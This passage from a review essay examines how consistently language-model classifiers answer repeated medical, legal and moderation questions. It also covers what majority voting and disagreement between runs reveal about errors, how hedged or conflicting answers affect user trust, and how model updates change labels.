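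Kopka and his co-authors summarised stability with kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If two runs agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was more stable than o4-mini-high, with a kappa of 0.85 compared with 0.70, but was right only 52% of the time. Of its 217 wrong answers, 216 recommended more urgent care than the patient needed.

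Newer models did better on a narrower task. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases covering ten urological emergencies, such as testicular torsion, and included milder cases and misleading details. In August 2026 they submitted each case three times to each of six chat services. Two urologists read every reply and recorded the recommended destination: an emergency department, an outpatient clinic or home.

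GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the same category all three times in 94% of the cases. The other models ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for Ant Afu, a Chinese health service. Accuracy ranged from 81% for Claude to 94% for Qwen 3.8-MAX, although no two models differed by enough to rule out chance.

Half of the 50 cases needed emergency care, and four of the models recognised all of these on every run. Kimi 3.0 missed one emergency on one run. Claude missed three emergencies at least once each, with five misses in the nine runs on those cases. Claude must therefore have given the right advice on at least one run for at least two of these cases, so whether a patient with one of those conditions went to hospital could depend on which reply they got.

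Most changes between runs are less serious than that. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared two rounds of answers to patients' questions about respiratory problems, with 150 pairs of answers per model. The two answers were clinically consistent in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. They contradicted each other outright in only one, three and five pairs, respectively.

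Models were much less stable when they had to read images. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) showed 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs), five times each, to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and asked whether an artery in the heart was blocked. X-ray imaging of the arteries had already shown a blockage in 24 of the 36 patients. ChatGPT's agreement with itself had a kappa of 0.49, and Gemini's was 0.24.

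ChatGPT's majority answer over five runs was right on 67% of the ECGs. A program that always answers yes would score the same, but all its errors would be false alarms, while ChatGPT missed 11 blockages and raised one false alarm. Queen of Hearts, a network built for this one task, always gives the same output for the same ECG. It was right on 86%, with one missed blockage and four false alarms. The sample is too small to show that it is more accurate than ChatGPT overall, but the difference in missed blockages is unlikely to be due to chance.

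The clearest example of stable error comes from dentistry. *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data* (Llorente de Pedro, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 the clinical notes and an X-ray for 30 patients with reversible pulpitis, a treatable inflammation inside a tooth, and ran each case 30 times. GPT-5 named the right tooth, diagnosis and treatment in more than 96% of runs. But when it had to list the X-ray findings behind the diagnosis, experts marked only 4.67% of its answers correct. For 18 of the 30 patients, they marked all 30 descriptions wrong.

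Those marks agreed 95% of the time, which the study's scale classes as "almost perfect" repeatability. The X-ray descriptions would look about as good as the diagnoses to anyone who read only the repeatability figures. The diagnoses are also weaker evidence than they look, because every patient had reversible pulpitis, and a model that gave everyone that diagnosis would have scored 100%.

### Legal questions

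*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 cases that US federal courts of appeals had decided by two votes to one. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. Three models then chose the party that should win, 20 times per case at a temperature of zero.

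| | Cases with conflicting answers | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was by far the most stable, but it matched the courts barely more often than chance. At most 59% of its unanimous answers could have matched the court, even if all its correct answers were unanimous. High accuracy was unlikely because the judges themselves had split and the models saw only a summary. All three models are also out of date. The result still shows that a unanimous answer may be a poor guide to what a court will decide.

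A legal expert who compared conflicting answers to the same case found none of the analyses unsound. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In a free-speech case, for example, they sometimes found a restriction on advertising no broader than necessary and sometimes found it too broad. A lawyer who read only one of these answers could not have told from it that the next run might favour the other side.

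Questions about contracts have firmer answers. In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ten models on 30 questions about whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it (*Same Scores, Different Decisions*, 2026). Each question used a different contract, and they scored the answers against existing expert-style labels from a public dataset. Every model answered each question twelve times, three times in each of four formats. The formats changed which other statements the model saw and how many labels it had to give, but not the contract or the question.

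GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all twelve times on 28 of the 30 questions, more than any other language model in the test. Six of those 28 answers were wrong, and its accuracy on the 30 questions, 76%, was the lowest of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on only 25 questions, but only one of those answers was wrong, and it had the highest accuracy, 87%. On a much larger set of 2,091 judgments, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, about 82%, so the 30 questions may have been unusually hard for Astra.

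The researchers then gave four of the models twelve identical requests per question and compared the results with those from twelve requests in mixed formats. With identical requests, Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed an answer, though five of its 30 answers were wrong. Sonnet gave the same answer all twelve times on 29 questions when the requests were identical, and on 23 when the formats were mixed. A developer who only repeats the same request would therefore overestimate how consistent Sonnet's answers are.

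Answers can vary more between runs when the task is less constrained. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) twice had a model list the legal issues in the same set of judgments, at a temperature of zero. The first run found 78 issues and the second 83, but only 63 appeared in both.

### How often experts repeat themselves

Triage staff, like the pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice, can change their minds about a case. *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* reports a kappa of 0.33 for nurses who rated the same triage scenarios twice, and 0.18 for nursing students. It cautions that people may read a scenario differently each time if it leaves out details such as vital signs.

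Experts seem to repeat their own judgments more consistently when they follow a clear procedure. In *Development and Feasibility Study of a Triage Tool for Early Referral*, clinicians used a structured tool to decide which patients with chronic back and leg pain to refer for spinal cord stimulation. Their repeated ratings agreed 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89.

The models that Kopka and his co-authors tested had kappas between 0.65 and 0.97, and those in the urology study had kappas between 0.76 and 0.96. On written triage cases, language models therefore appear roughly as repeatable as people who follow a good procedure, and more repeatable than the nurses who were given sketchy scenarios. This comparison is loose because each study used different cases.

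ECGs may be an exception. In the study by Akar and colleagues, five emergency specialists each read every ECG once and agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.40. ChatGPT's repeated readings agreed only slightly more than the five specialists' readings did, and Gemini's agreed less. No physician read the same ECG twice. Neither of the legal studies had a judge or lawyer decide a case twice, so they provide no human figure to compare with the models' instability.

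### What majority voting can and cannot correct

An obvious response to changing answers is to run the classifier several times and take the most common label. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of labelling the harassment post correctly. With five independent runs, the vote is correct if at least three are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting has raised the chance of the right label from 60% to 68%. But if each run has a 60% chance of being wrong, the same calculation gives the vote a 68% chance of being wrong.

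| Runs | Vote correct if each run is right 60% of the time | Vote correct if each run is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With enough runs, the vote settles on the label the model gives most often. Voting therefore takes many runs to make a classifier nearly deterministic, and it improves accuracy only if the model's most frequent label is right more often than wrong in cases where its answers vary.

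The gain from taking a majority vote over repeated runs can be tiny. Suppose a model's label varies between runs on 100 cases. It is right 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40. Single runs get 52 right on average, and five-run votes get about 54. If such cases make up 15% of the total, voting raises overall accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point and takes five times as many runs.

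The measured effects are about this small. When Kopka and his co-authors took the majority of ten runs, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average across the 22 models, with changes ranging from −5 to +4. In the contract study, voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in either direction. The researchers also tested voting across three different formats on 93 more questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.4 points and the other three models lost between 0.6 and 1.0, but all four changes were within the range of chance.

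Voting has a better record on reasoning problems with open-ended answers, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite. This is probably because wrong answers to a sum can be many different numbers, so they are less likely to outvote the right one. With only two or three labels, a classifier's errors are more likely to match each other.

#### Why ten runs are not ten witnesses

A jury's vote is informative because its members can make different mistakes. Repeated runs of one model share the same training and the same reading of the case. The random draws may be independent, but they all have the same bias, like repeated tosses of a weighted coin.

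GPT-5 mini was wrong 20% of the time. If each run had independently had a 20% chance of error on every hypothesis, all ten runs would have been wrong together on about one hypothesis in ten million (0.2¹⁰). All ten were wrong on about 100 of the 719 hypotheses.

Comparing different models is a better check than rerunning one model, though different models also share errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but the paper concludes that they were following a shared pattern of their own rather than human judgment.

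#### Votes that lean one way

A developer who knows the direction of a model's errors can combine its repeated answers in a way that offsets them. When the OpenAI models erred, they nearly always advised too much urgency, so Kopka and his co-authors also tried taking the least urgent advice from the ten runs. This raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average. For o4-mini-high, the share of self-care cases answered correctly rose from 48% to 77%.

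Taking the least urgent advice from ten runs is dangerous in an emergency, because one mistaken run is enough to keep a patient away from hospital. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so average accuracy hardly reflects this danger. GPT-5 failed to recommend emergency care in two or three of its 20 runs on those two cases, depending on whether it used reasoning, and the rule would have turned these errors into a wrong final answer. A hospital that considers a missed emergency much worse than an unnecessary visit would want to take the most urgent advice instead, even though doing so lowered average accuracy by 6 points.

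### Changing answers as a warning of error

Repeated runs may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the answers. Their figures and those for the 93 further contract questions let us calculate how much this would catch. In the table, a case counts as "changing" if its answers differed. For the contract questions, this includes a few cases with a failed request, and the twelve requests used mixed formats. Jev is a model designed to choose among fixed options.

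| | Changing cases | Wrong answers on changing cases | Wrong answers on unanimous cases | Share of all errors found on changing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, hypotheses | 13% | 46% | 16% | 30% |
| Jev, contracts | 10% | 67% | 20% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, contracts | 17% | 44% | 14% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, contracts | 23% | 50% | 11% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, contracts | 18% | 49% | 8% | 58% |

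When answers to a case changed between runs, they were wrong about half of the time, three to six times as often as when every run agreed. A lawyer who reviewed the 18% of questions on which Sonnet's answer changed would see 58% of its errors, compared with about 18% in a random sample of the same size.

An answer that stays the same across runs is much weaker evidence of correctness than a changing answer is of error. Between 42% and 74% of the errors on contracts came from questions where the model gave the same wrong answer all twelve times. Jev was unanimous more often than the three language models, and its unanimous answers were the least reliable. A company that sent a lawyer only the cases where the answer changed would save the most money with Jev but also let the most errors through.

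In medical studies, too, the link between agreement and accuracy varies by model. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's runs that gave its most common diagnosis correlated with accuracy at 0.35 after five runs and about 0.5 after fifteen. For the older GPT-4o, no measure of agreement predicted accuracy, however many runs the researchers used. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* examined GPT-4's answers to medical exam cases and found no significant difference in repeatability between right and wrong diagnoses under four of five prompts.

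When a model gives the same answer in nine runs out of ten, that answer may have less than a 90% chance of being right. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* calculated confidence scores from agreement between runs on difficult clinical problems. The scores were higher than the models' accuracy for all the leading models it examined, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and were even further off for smaller models. A classifier that used these scores to decide when to abstain would refer too few cases to a person.

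If a model gives one label 90% of the time, all its answers will match in 73% of three-run tests, 59% of five-run tests and 35% of ten-run tests. A case that is unanimous after three runs, as most of the urology cases were, may therefore get a different label within ten.

When a model reports a probability, one run may reveal most of the unstable cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had Jev decide whether written answers met the items on a marking scheme, and repeated the test five times. On a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All the changes were on items that Jev gave an average probability between 40% and 60%, so a developer could have flagged those items without repeating the test.

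To find the errors that a model makes on every run, a company has to have an expert check some of its unanimous answers. If Sonnet's unanimous answers are wrong 8% of the time, a lawyer who checks a random sample of 100 will find about eight errors and can then look for what they have in common.

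## How stated uncertainty and changing answers affect trust

A nurse or lawyer who sees a classifier's answer still has to decide whether to follow it. One claim is that people trust a system that gives consistent answers, and another is that they trust one that states its uncertainty. How well the evidence supports each claim depends on what researchers measure.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

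Trust is what people say about a system, such as how capable they think it is or whether they would use it again, while reliance is what they do, such as how often they follow its advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

Suppose three moderators each see a classifier's Yes-or-No verdicts on the same 100 posts, and 80 of the verdicts are right.

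| | Right verdicts overruled | Wrong verdicts overruled | Verdicts followed | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Moderator B | 5 | 15 | 80 | 90 |
| Moderator C | 16 | 4 | 80 | 68 |

B and C follow the classifier equally often, but B mostly overrules the classifier's mistakes, while C overrules verdicts at random. A study that reported only how often people followed the advice would not show this difference.

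### Two ways of wording doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 online workers in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. They could use any source, including an internet search.

One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. One of these three groups saw no answers that expressed doubt. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The system was right on four of the eight questions. The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was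 right.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Own answers correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

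People who read "I'm not sure" agreed with the system less often than people who saw no hedges, had less confidence in its answers, were less willing to use it, and got more questions right. All four differences were statistically significant. Impersonal wording moved agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same direction, but those differences could be due to chance. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system, so these results don't prove that the first-person wording works better.

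In an exploratory analysis, the researchers separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often people's own answers were correct.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
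| "It's not clear" group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The system without hedges helped people when it was right and halved their accuracy when it was wrong. Hedges reduced this loss, but people who read a hedged wrong answer still did worse than people with no AI.

The "I'm not sure" group was also better at resisting wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6%, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw a hedge). The first-person wording may therefore have made people warier of the whole system, and the impersonal wording only of the answer it was attached to. People's explanations fit this reading. About 21% of the first-person group said the doubt came from the system's own limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

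Random hedging improved people's accuracy here because the system was wrong half the time. An impersonal hedge lowered their accuracy by 11.7 points when the system was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the system was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, random impersonal hedges would make people less accurate with any system that is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 74%. A developer with a more accurate system would need to put hedges mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong.

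The experiment also shows why researchers should not rely on questionnaires alone. In the three groups with AI, people said they used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people counted reading the list of links as reading the sources.

### What readers infer from wording and length

A model's internal scores may contain useful information about its errors that readers never see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information is lost. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

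The researchers used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to compare how well the two sets of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The overestimate may be a different size in everyday use, because the researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

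In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations in which the researchers had varied the wording and length. "I am not sure" produced lower estimates than "I am somewhat sure", which produced lower estimates than "I am sure". People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a single sentence giving the answer and the level of confidence. But the long explanations did not help them spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for the single sentence.

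Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of low-confidence answers worded with "I am not sure". In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not have a better one. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model.

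In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search the internet, and the first-person hedge improved their answers. Stated uncertainty seems to help most when readers can look for more information. A moderator who sees "60%" on the harassment post may have to guess unless they can read the rest of the conversation.

### What hedging words mean

A hedge works only if readers infer the same degree of uncertainty that the model uses it to express. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 expressions of uncertainty from psychological research, with the average probability people attach to each. For example, "impossible" is 0%, "toss-up" is 50% and "definite" is 99%. They found that language models often use words such as "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people attach to them.

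To test whether the human values work for models, the researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 include such expressions in their answers, used the table to convert the expressions to probabilities, and checked whether right answers had higher probabilities. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. They did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, so a reader who trusted its more confident answers there would have been misled.

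The proposed remedy is to learn the probability each phrase stands for from the model's record of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model marks 100 answers as "possible" and 85 are right. For that model, "possible" should count as roughly 85%, whatever people mean by it. Duan and colleagues fit these values by minimising the cross-entropy between each answer's probability and whether it was right. They keep the values of similar phrases close together because some phrases are rare. Software can then convert the phrase to a number, but a person who reads only the phrase will still misunderstand it.

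A hedge can also disappear when a second model rewrites the text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. A radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

Five models reworded 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty.

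| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Rewriting it as a news report | 44–75% |
| Paraphrasing a radiology sentence | 24–38% |
| Simplifying it for a patient | 13–27% |

These figures count slight changes as well as clear ones, and people agreed only weakly about which of two texts was more certain. But the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did. Most of the models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. Exceptions included Llama 3.3, which more often reduced the certainty of radiology sentences.

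Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in radiology, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

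Setting the temperature to zero, which developers often do to keep outputs stable, made all five models distort the certainty of scientific findings more, mostly by adding certainty. With an explicit instruction to preserve certainty, increases and decreases in certainty were roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewritten findings still differed in certainty from the originals.

### Readers who see conflicting answers

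Most users see only one run, so they don't learn that another run might have given a different answer. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people see more than one. The researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages by an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers measured how capable people thought the AI was, how well they answered three questions about the content, and whether they switched from their original answer to the AI's.

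People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. The next table shows how many people switched answers, counting only those whose original answer differed from the AI's. Where three passages conflicted, "the AI's answer" means the answer that appeared in two of them.

| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
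| Three passages that conflicted | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, and 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. When the passages conflicted, people relied on the AI less, but their reliance fell about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong. By this measure, their reliance did not become more appropriate, although the groups were small.

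The results on comprehension are more encouraging. People who saw a conflict answered more of the questions correctly, after adjusting for factors such as the share of passages that were right, and some said the differences had made them stop and think. However, the raw averages were about the same, and the benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. Many people who saw three passages went with the majority, which is a weak method when one model's runs share the same errors.

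Lee and colleagues suggest showing two outputs when a model is less than about 90% accurate, and one when it is more accurate. A single trivia question is weak evidence for this threshold and for how professionals would respond. A doctor who sees two conflicting diagnoses can examine the patient again and may be less inclined than a lay reader to follow either one.

Users also notice contradictions and misleading confidence outside experiments. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), one student described a model that kept jumping from one pin number to another, and several said that confident answers could mislead people. These comments don't show whether the students then relied on the model less.

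### Whether consistency or admitted doubt earns trust

The Nobel experiment fairly directly supports the claim that consistency earns trust. When passages agreed with each other, people thought better of the AI and almost always followed them. But people followed agreeing passages just as readily when they were wrong, so consistency raised trust without making it more justified. A lawyer who checks a classifier by asking it again could be misled in the same way, since models repeat many of their errors on every run.

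The claim that expressing uncertainty increases trust has less support. In the medical experiment, neither wording significantly changed people's belief that the system was trustworthy, and "I'm not sure" made them less willing to use it. One participant found the system's answers too non-committal to trust. The first-person hedge did improve accuracy, which is a better reason for using that wording than popularity.

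That experiment was a hard test of the claim, however. The hedges were random, so the doubt they expressed wasn't justified, and people answered only eight questions, which gave them little chance to learn whether it was. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of a music-recommendation chatbot in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most. Expressing doubt may therefore increase trust when the doubt is accurate and people use the system long enough to notice. Testing this would require an experiment that lasts for weeks and in which people learn which answers were right.

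A platform can have both consistent answers and stated uncertainty, because a classifier can report 60% for the harassment post on every run.

Trust is also a poor design goal, because the easiest ways to raise it in these experiments were to leave out hedges, write longer explanations and show only outputs that agree, and none of these helped people recognise errors. A platform that tests its classifier with real users should count right and wrong verdicts separately, as in the table of three moderators.

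### Advice and binding decisions

In all three experiments, people received an answer and then made their own decision. A user whose post a platform removes has no such choice, so asking how often she follows the classifier makes no sense. The experiments didn't measure the outcomes that matter more in her case, such as whether she considers the removal fair, appeals it, or stays on the platform.

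The results apply more directly to a moderator or nurse who reviews a classifier's recommendations, because that person can overrule them. But such reviewers handle far more than eight cases and have training that the participants lacked. They may learn which expressions of uncertainty to take seriously, or they may stop reading them.

Reviewers also need to know why a classifier is uncertain, which "I'm not sure" and "60%" both leave out. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) attributes uncertainty to missing knowledge, outcomes that naturally vary, or ambiguous questions. Each source calls for a different response. For example, a moderator can look up missing context, but someone has to clarify a vague rule.

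When software applies a threshold and nobody reviews the result, the decision depends only on the number, not the wording. The platform should therefore store the probability in its own field, where no later model can turn "may break the rule" into "breaks the rule". If it tells users how sure it was, it can attach a fixed phrase to each range of probabilities instead of having a model write the notice. Experiments on advice cannot show whether the author of the harassment post would accept the removal more readily, or resent it more, after learning that it was a close case.

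## Whether consistency costs adaptability

"Adaptability" can mean at least three abilities: fitting a decision to the details of a case, changing as the world changes, and learning from people the system would otherwise turn away. A deterministic classifier can do the first, can do the second if someone updates it, and has trouble only with the third. The common objection that repeatable decisions can't adapt to varied circumstances, a tension Elliott calls the "stability dilemma", is therefore too broad.

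### Fitting the decision to the details of a case

Lawyers have long debated whether laws should be rules or standards. A platform that bans a list of slurs has a rule, while one that bans "harassment" and leaves reviewers to decide what counts has a standard. Rules are often considered blunt because a list of slurs catches jokes between friends and misses threats that contain no slur.

Kaplow (1992), in the economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, separates the question of when the law gets its content from the question of how much detail it takes into account. This complaint confuses the two. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a judge applies it. Either can be detailed or crude, so bluntness comes from a lack of detail and not from deciding in advance.

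The same is true of a classifier. If its input records 20 yes-or-no facts about a post, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. A fixed classifier can assign a separate label to each combination and still give the same label whenever that combination recurs. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predicted that technology would make laws that work this way practical. They expected these laws, which they called "micro-directives", to have the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

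A fixed classifier can't use a detail that its input leaves out. If a phrase is an insult from a stranger but teasing between friends, a classifier that sees only the text can't tell which it is. Sampling its answers doesn't help, because the random draw doesn't depend on whether the users are friends. If the platform adds the users' earlier messages to the input, a fixed classifier can tell most of the cases apart. A human reviewer can notice that something is missing and look for it, though a classifier can refer such cases to a person.

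The rule can also leave out a relevant detail. In *Snell v. United Specialty*, one of the court cases Elliott studied, a judge asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, although the answer did not affect the outcome. A classifier told to apply only the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" would ignore the purpose of the insurance policy every time it ran, unless someone added that purpose to the instructions.

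Kaplow also points out that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. A fixed language model that applies a ban on "harassment" is an odd mixture of the two, because its ruling on every possible post is already settled but nobody knows most of those rulings. Letting users test drafts before publishing would make the rulings more predictable, but it would also help people find insults that get through.

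### Locked and updated systems

A locked classifier keeps the same model, instructions and threshold, so it can't follow changes in language or norms unless they reach it through the input. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, tested 20 models on matched sentences with and without newly coined words. Six changed their label more than 10% of the time.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) directly compared locked and updated classifiers. They had 23 language-model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, then trained detectors to recognise the rewrites. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written abstracts.

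| What the detector learned from | Share of rewrites it caught |
|---|---|
| The version it was judging and all earlier ones from the same company | 99.3% (median) |
| Earlier versions only | at least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| GPT-4 only, never updated | at most 0.6% for each OpenAI version from GPT-5 on |

However, a locked detector sometimes keeps working. One trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, a much later model, so a classifier's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. New training data can't simply replace the old, because detectors trained only on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Few classification tasks change as abruptly as this one. A rule against harassment, for example, would probably go out of date more slowly.

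Language-model classifiers have an advantage over these detectors because their prompt contains the rule. To ban a new kind of insult, a platform can add a sentence to the rule without retraining the model, though it then has to rerun old cases, as after any change to the prompt.

### How many labels change with a new model

*RADE* (2026), a framework for the safe use of language models, gives a simple measure of how much an update changes. It is the probability that two successive versions give different outcomes for the same case:

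D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a case drawn from the platform's traffic, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes the old and new versions give for it. Some changes may be corrections, so a value above zero isn't a failure in itself.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured such changes on a task where models grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They kept the prompt the same, set the temperature to zero, and counted a grade as right if it matched the human grade.

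| Update | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | about 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 22.6% | about 10% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | about 7% |

The paper describes its percentages as shares of the grades that had been right, but they match its accuracy figures only if they are shares of all grades, which is how the table presents them. The approximate figures follow from the change in overall accuracy.

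Even the successful update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed at least 28% of the grades, and roughly a quarter of those changes were for the worse. The switch to GPT-5 Mini made nearly half of the previously correct grades wrong. With a second prompt, which made the models answer a list of questions about each passage, that switch did much less damage and overall accuracy rose. A developer therefore has to test an update with the prompt that the platform uses. The smallest change in the table may be partly run-to-run variation, because when the researchers repeated the Gemini runs, they checked only that overall accuracy was stable, not whether individual grades changed.

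Grading relevance on four levels leaves more room for disagreement than applying a clear Yes-or-No rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that moderation labels stayed highly consistent when different models applied the same written policy. The remaining differences were systematic. For example, Gemini 3.5 labelled many posts as merely "rude" that Gemma 4 had labelled as threats or intolerance. A platform that switched between them might see one kind of post change category at once.

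Updating a model can also shift its scores overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Sunkavalli (2026) had several models score student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. The average score shifted with every change of version, in one case by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that kept the same pass mark would have passed different students on the same essays.

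### Changes that nobody announced

A platform that rents a model can't be sure of keeping the same version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider was free to use that name for an updated version.

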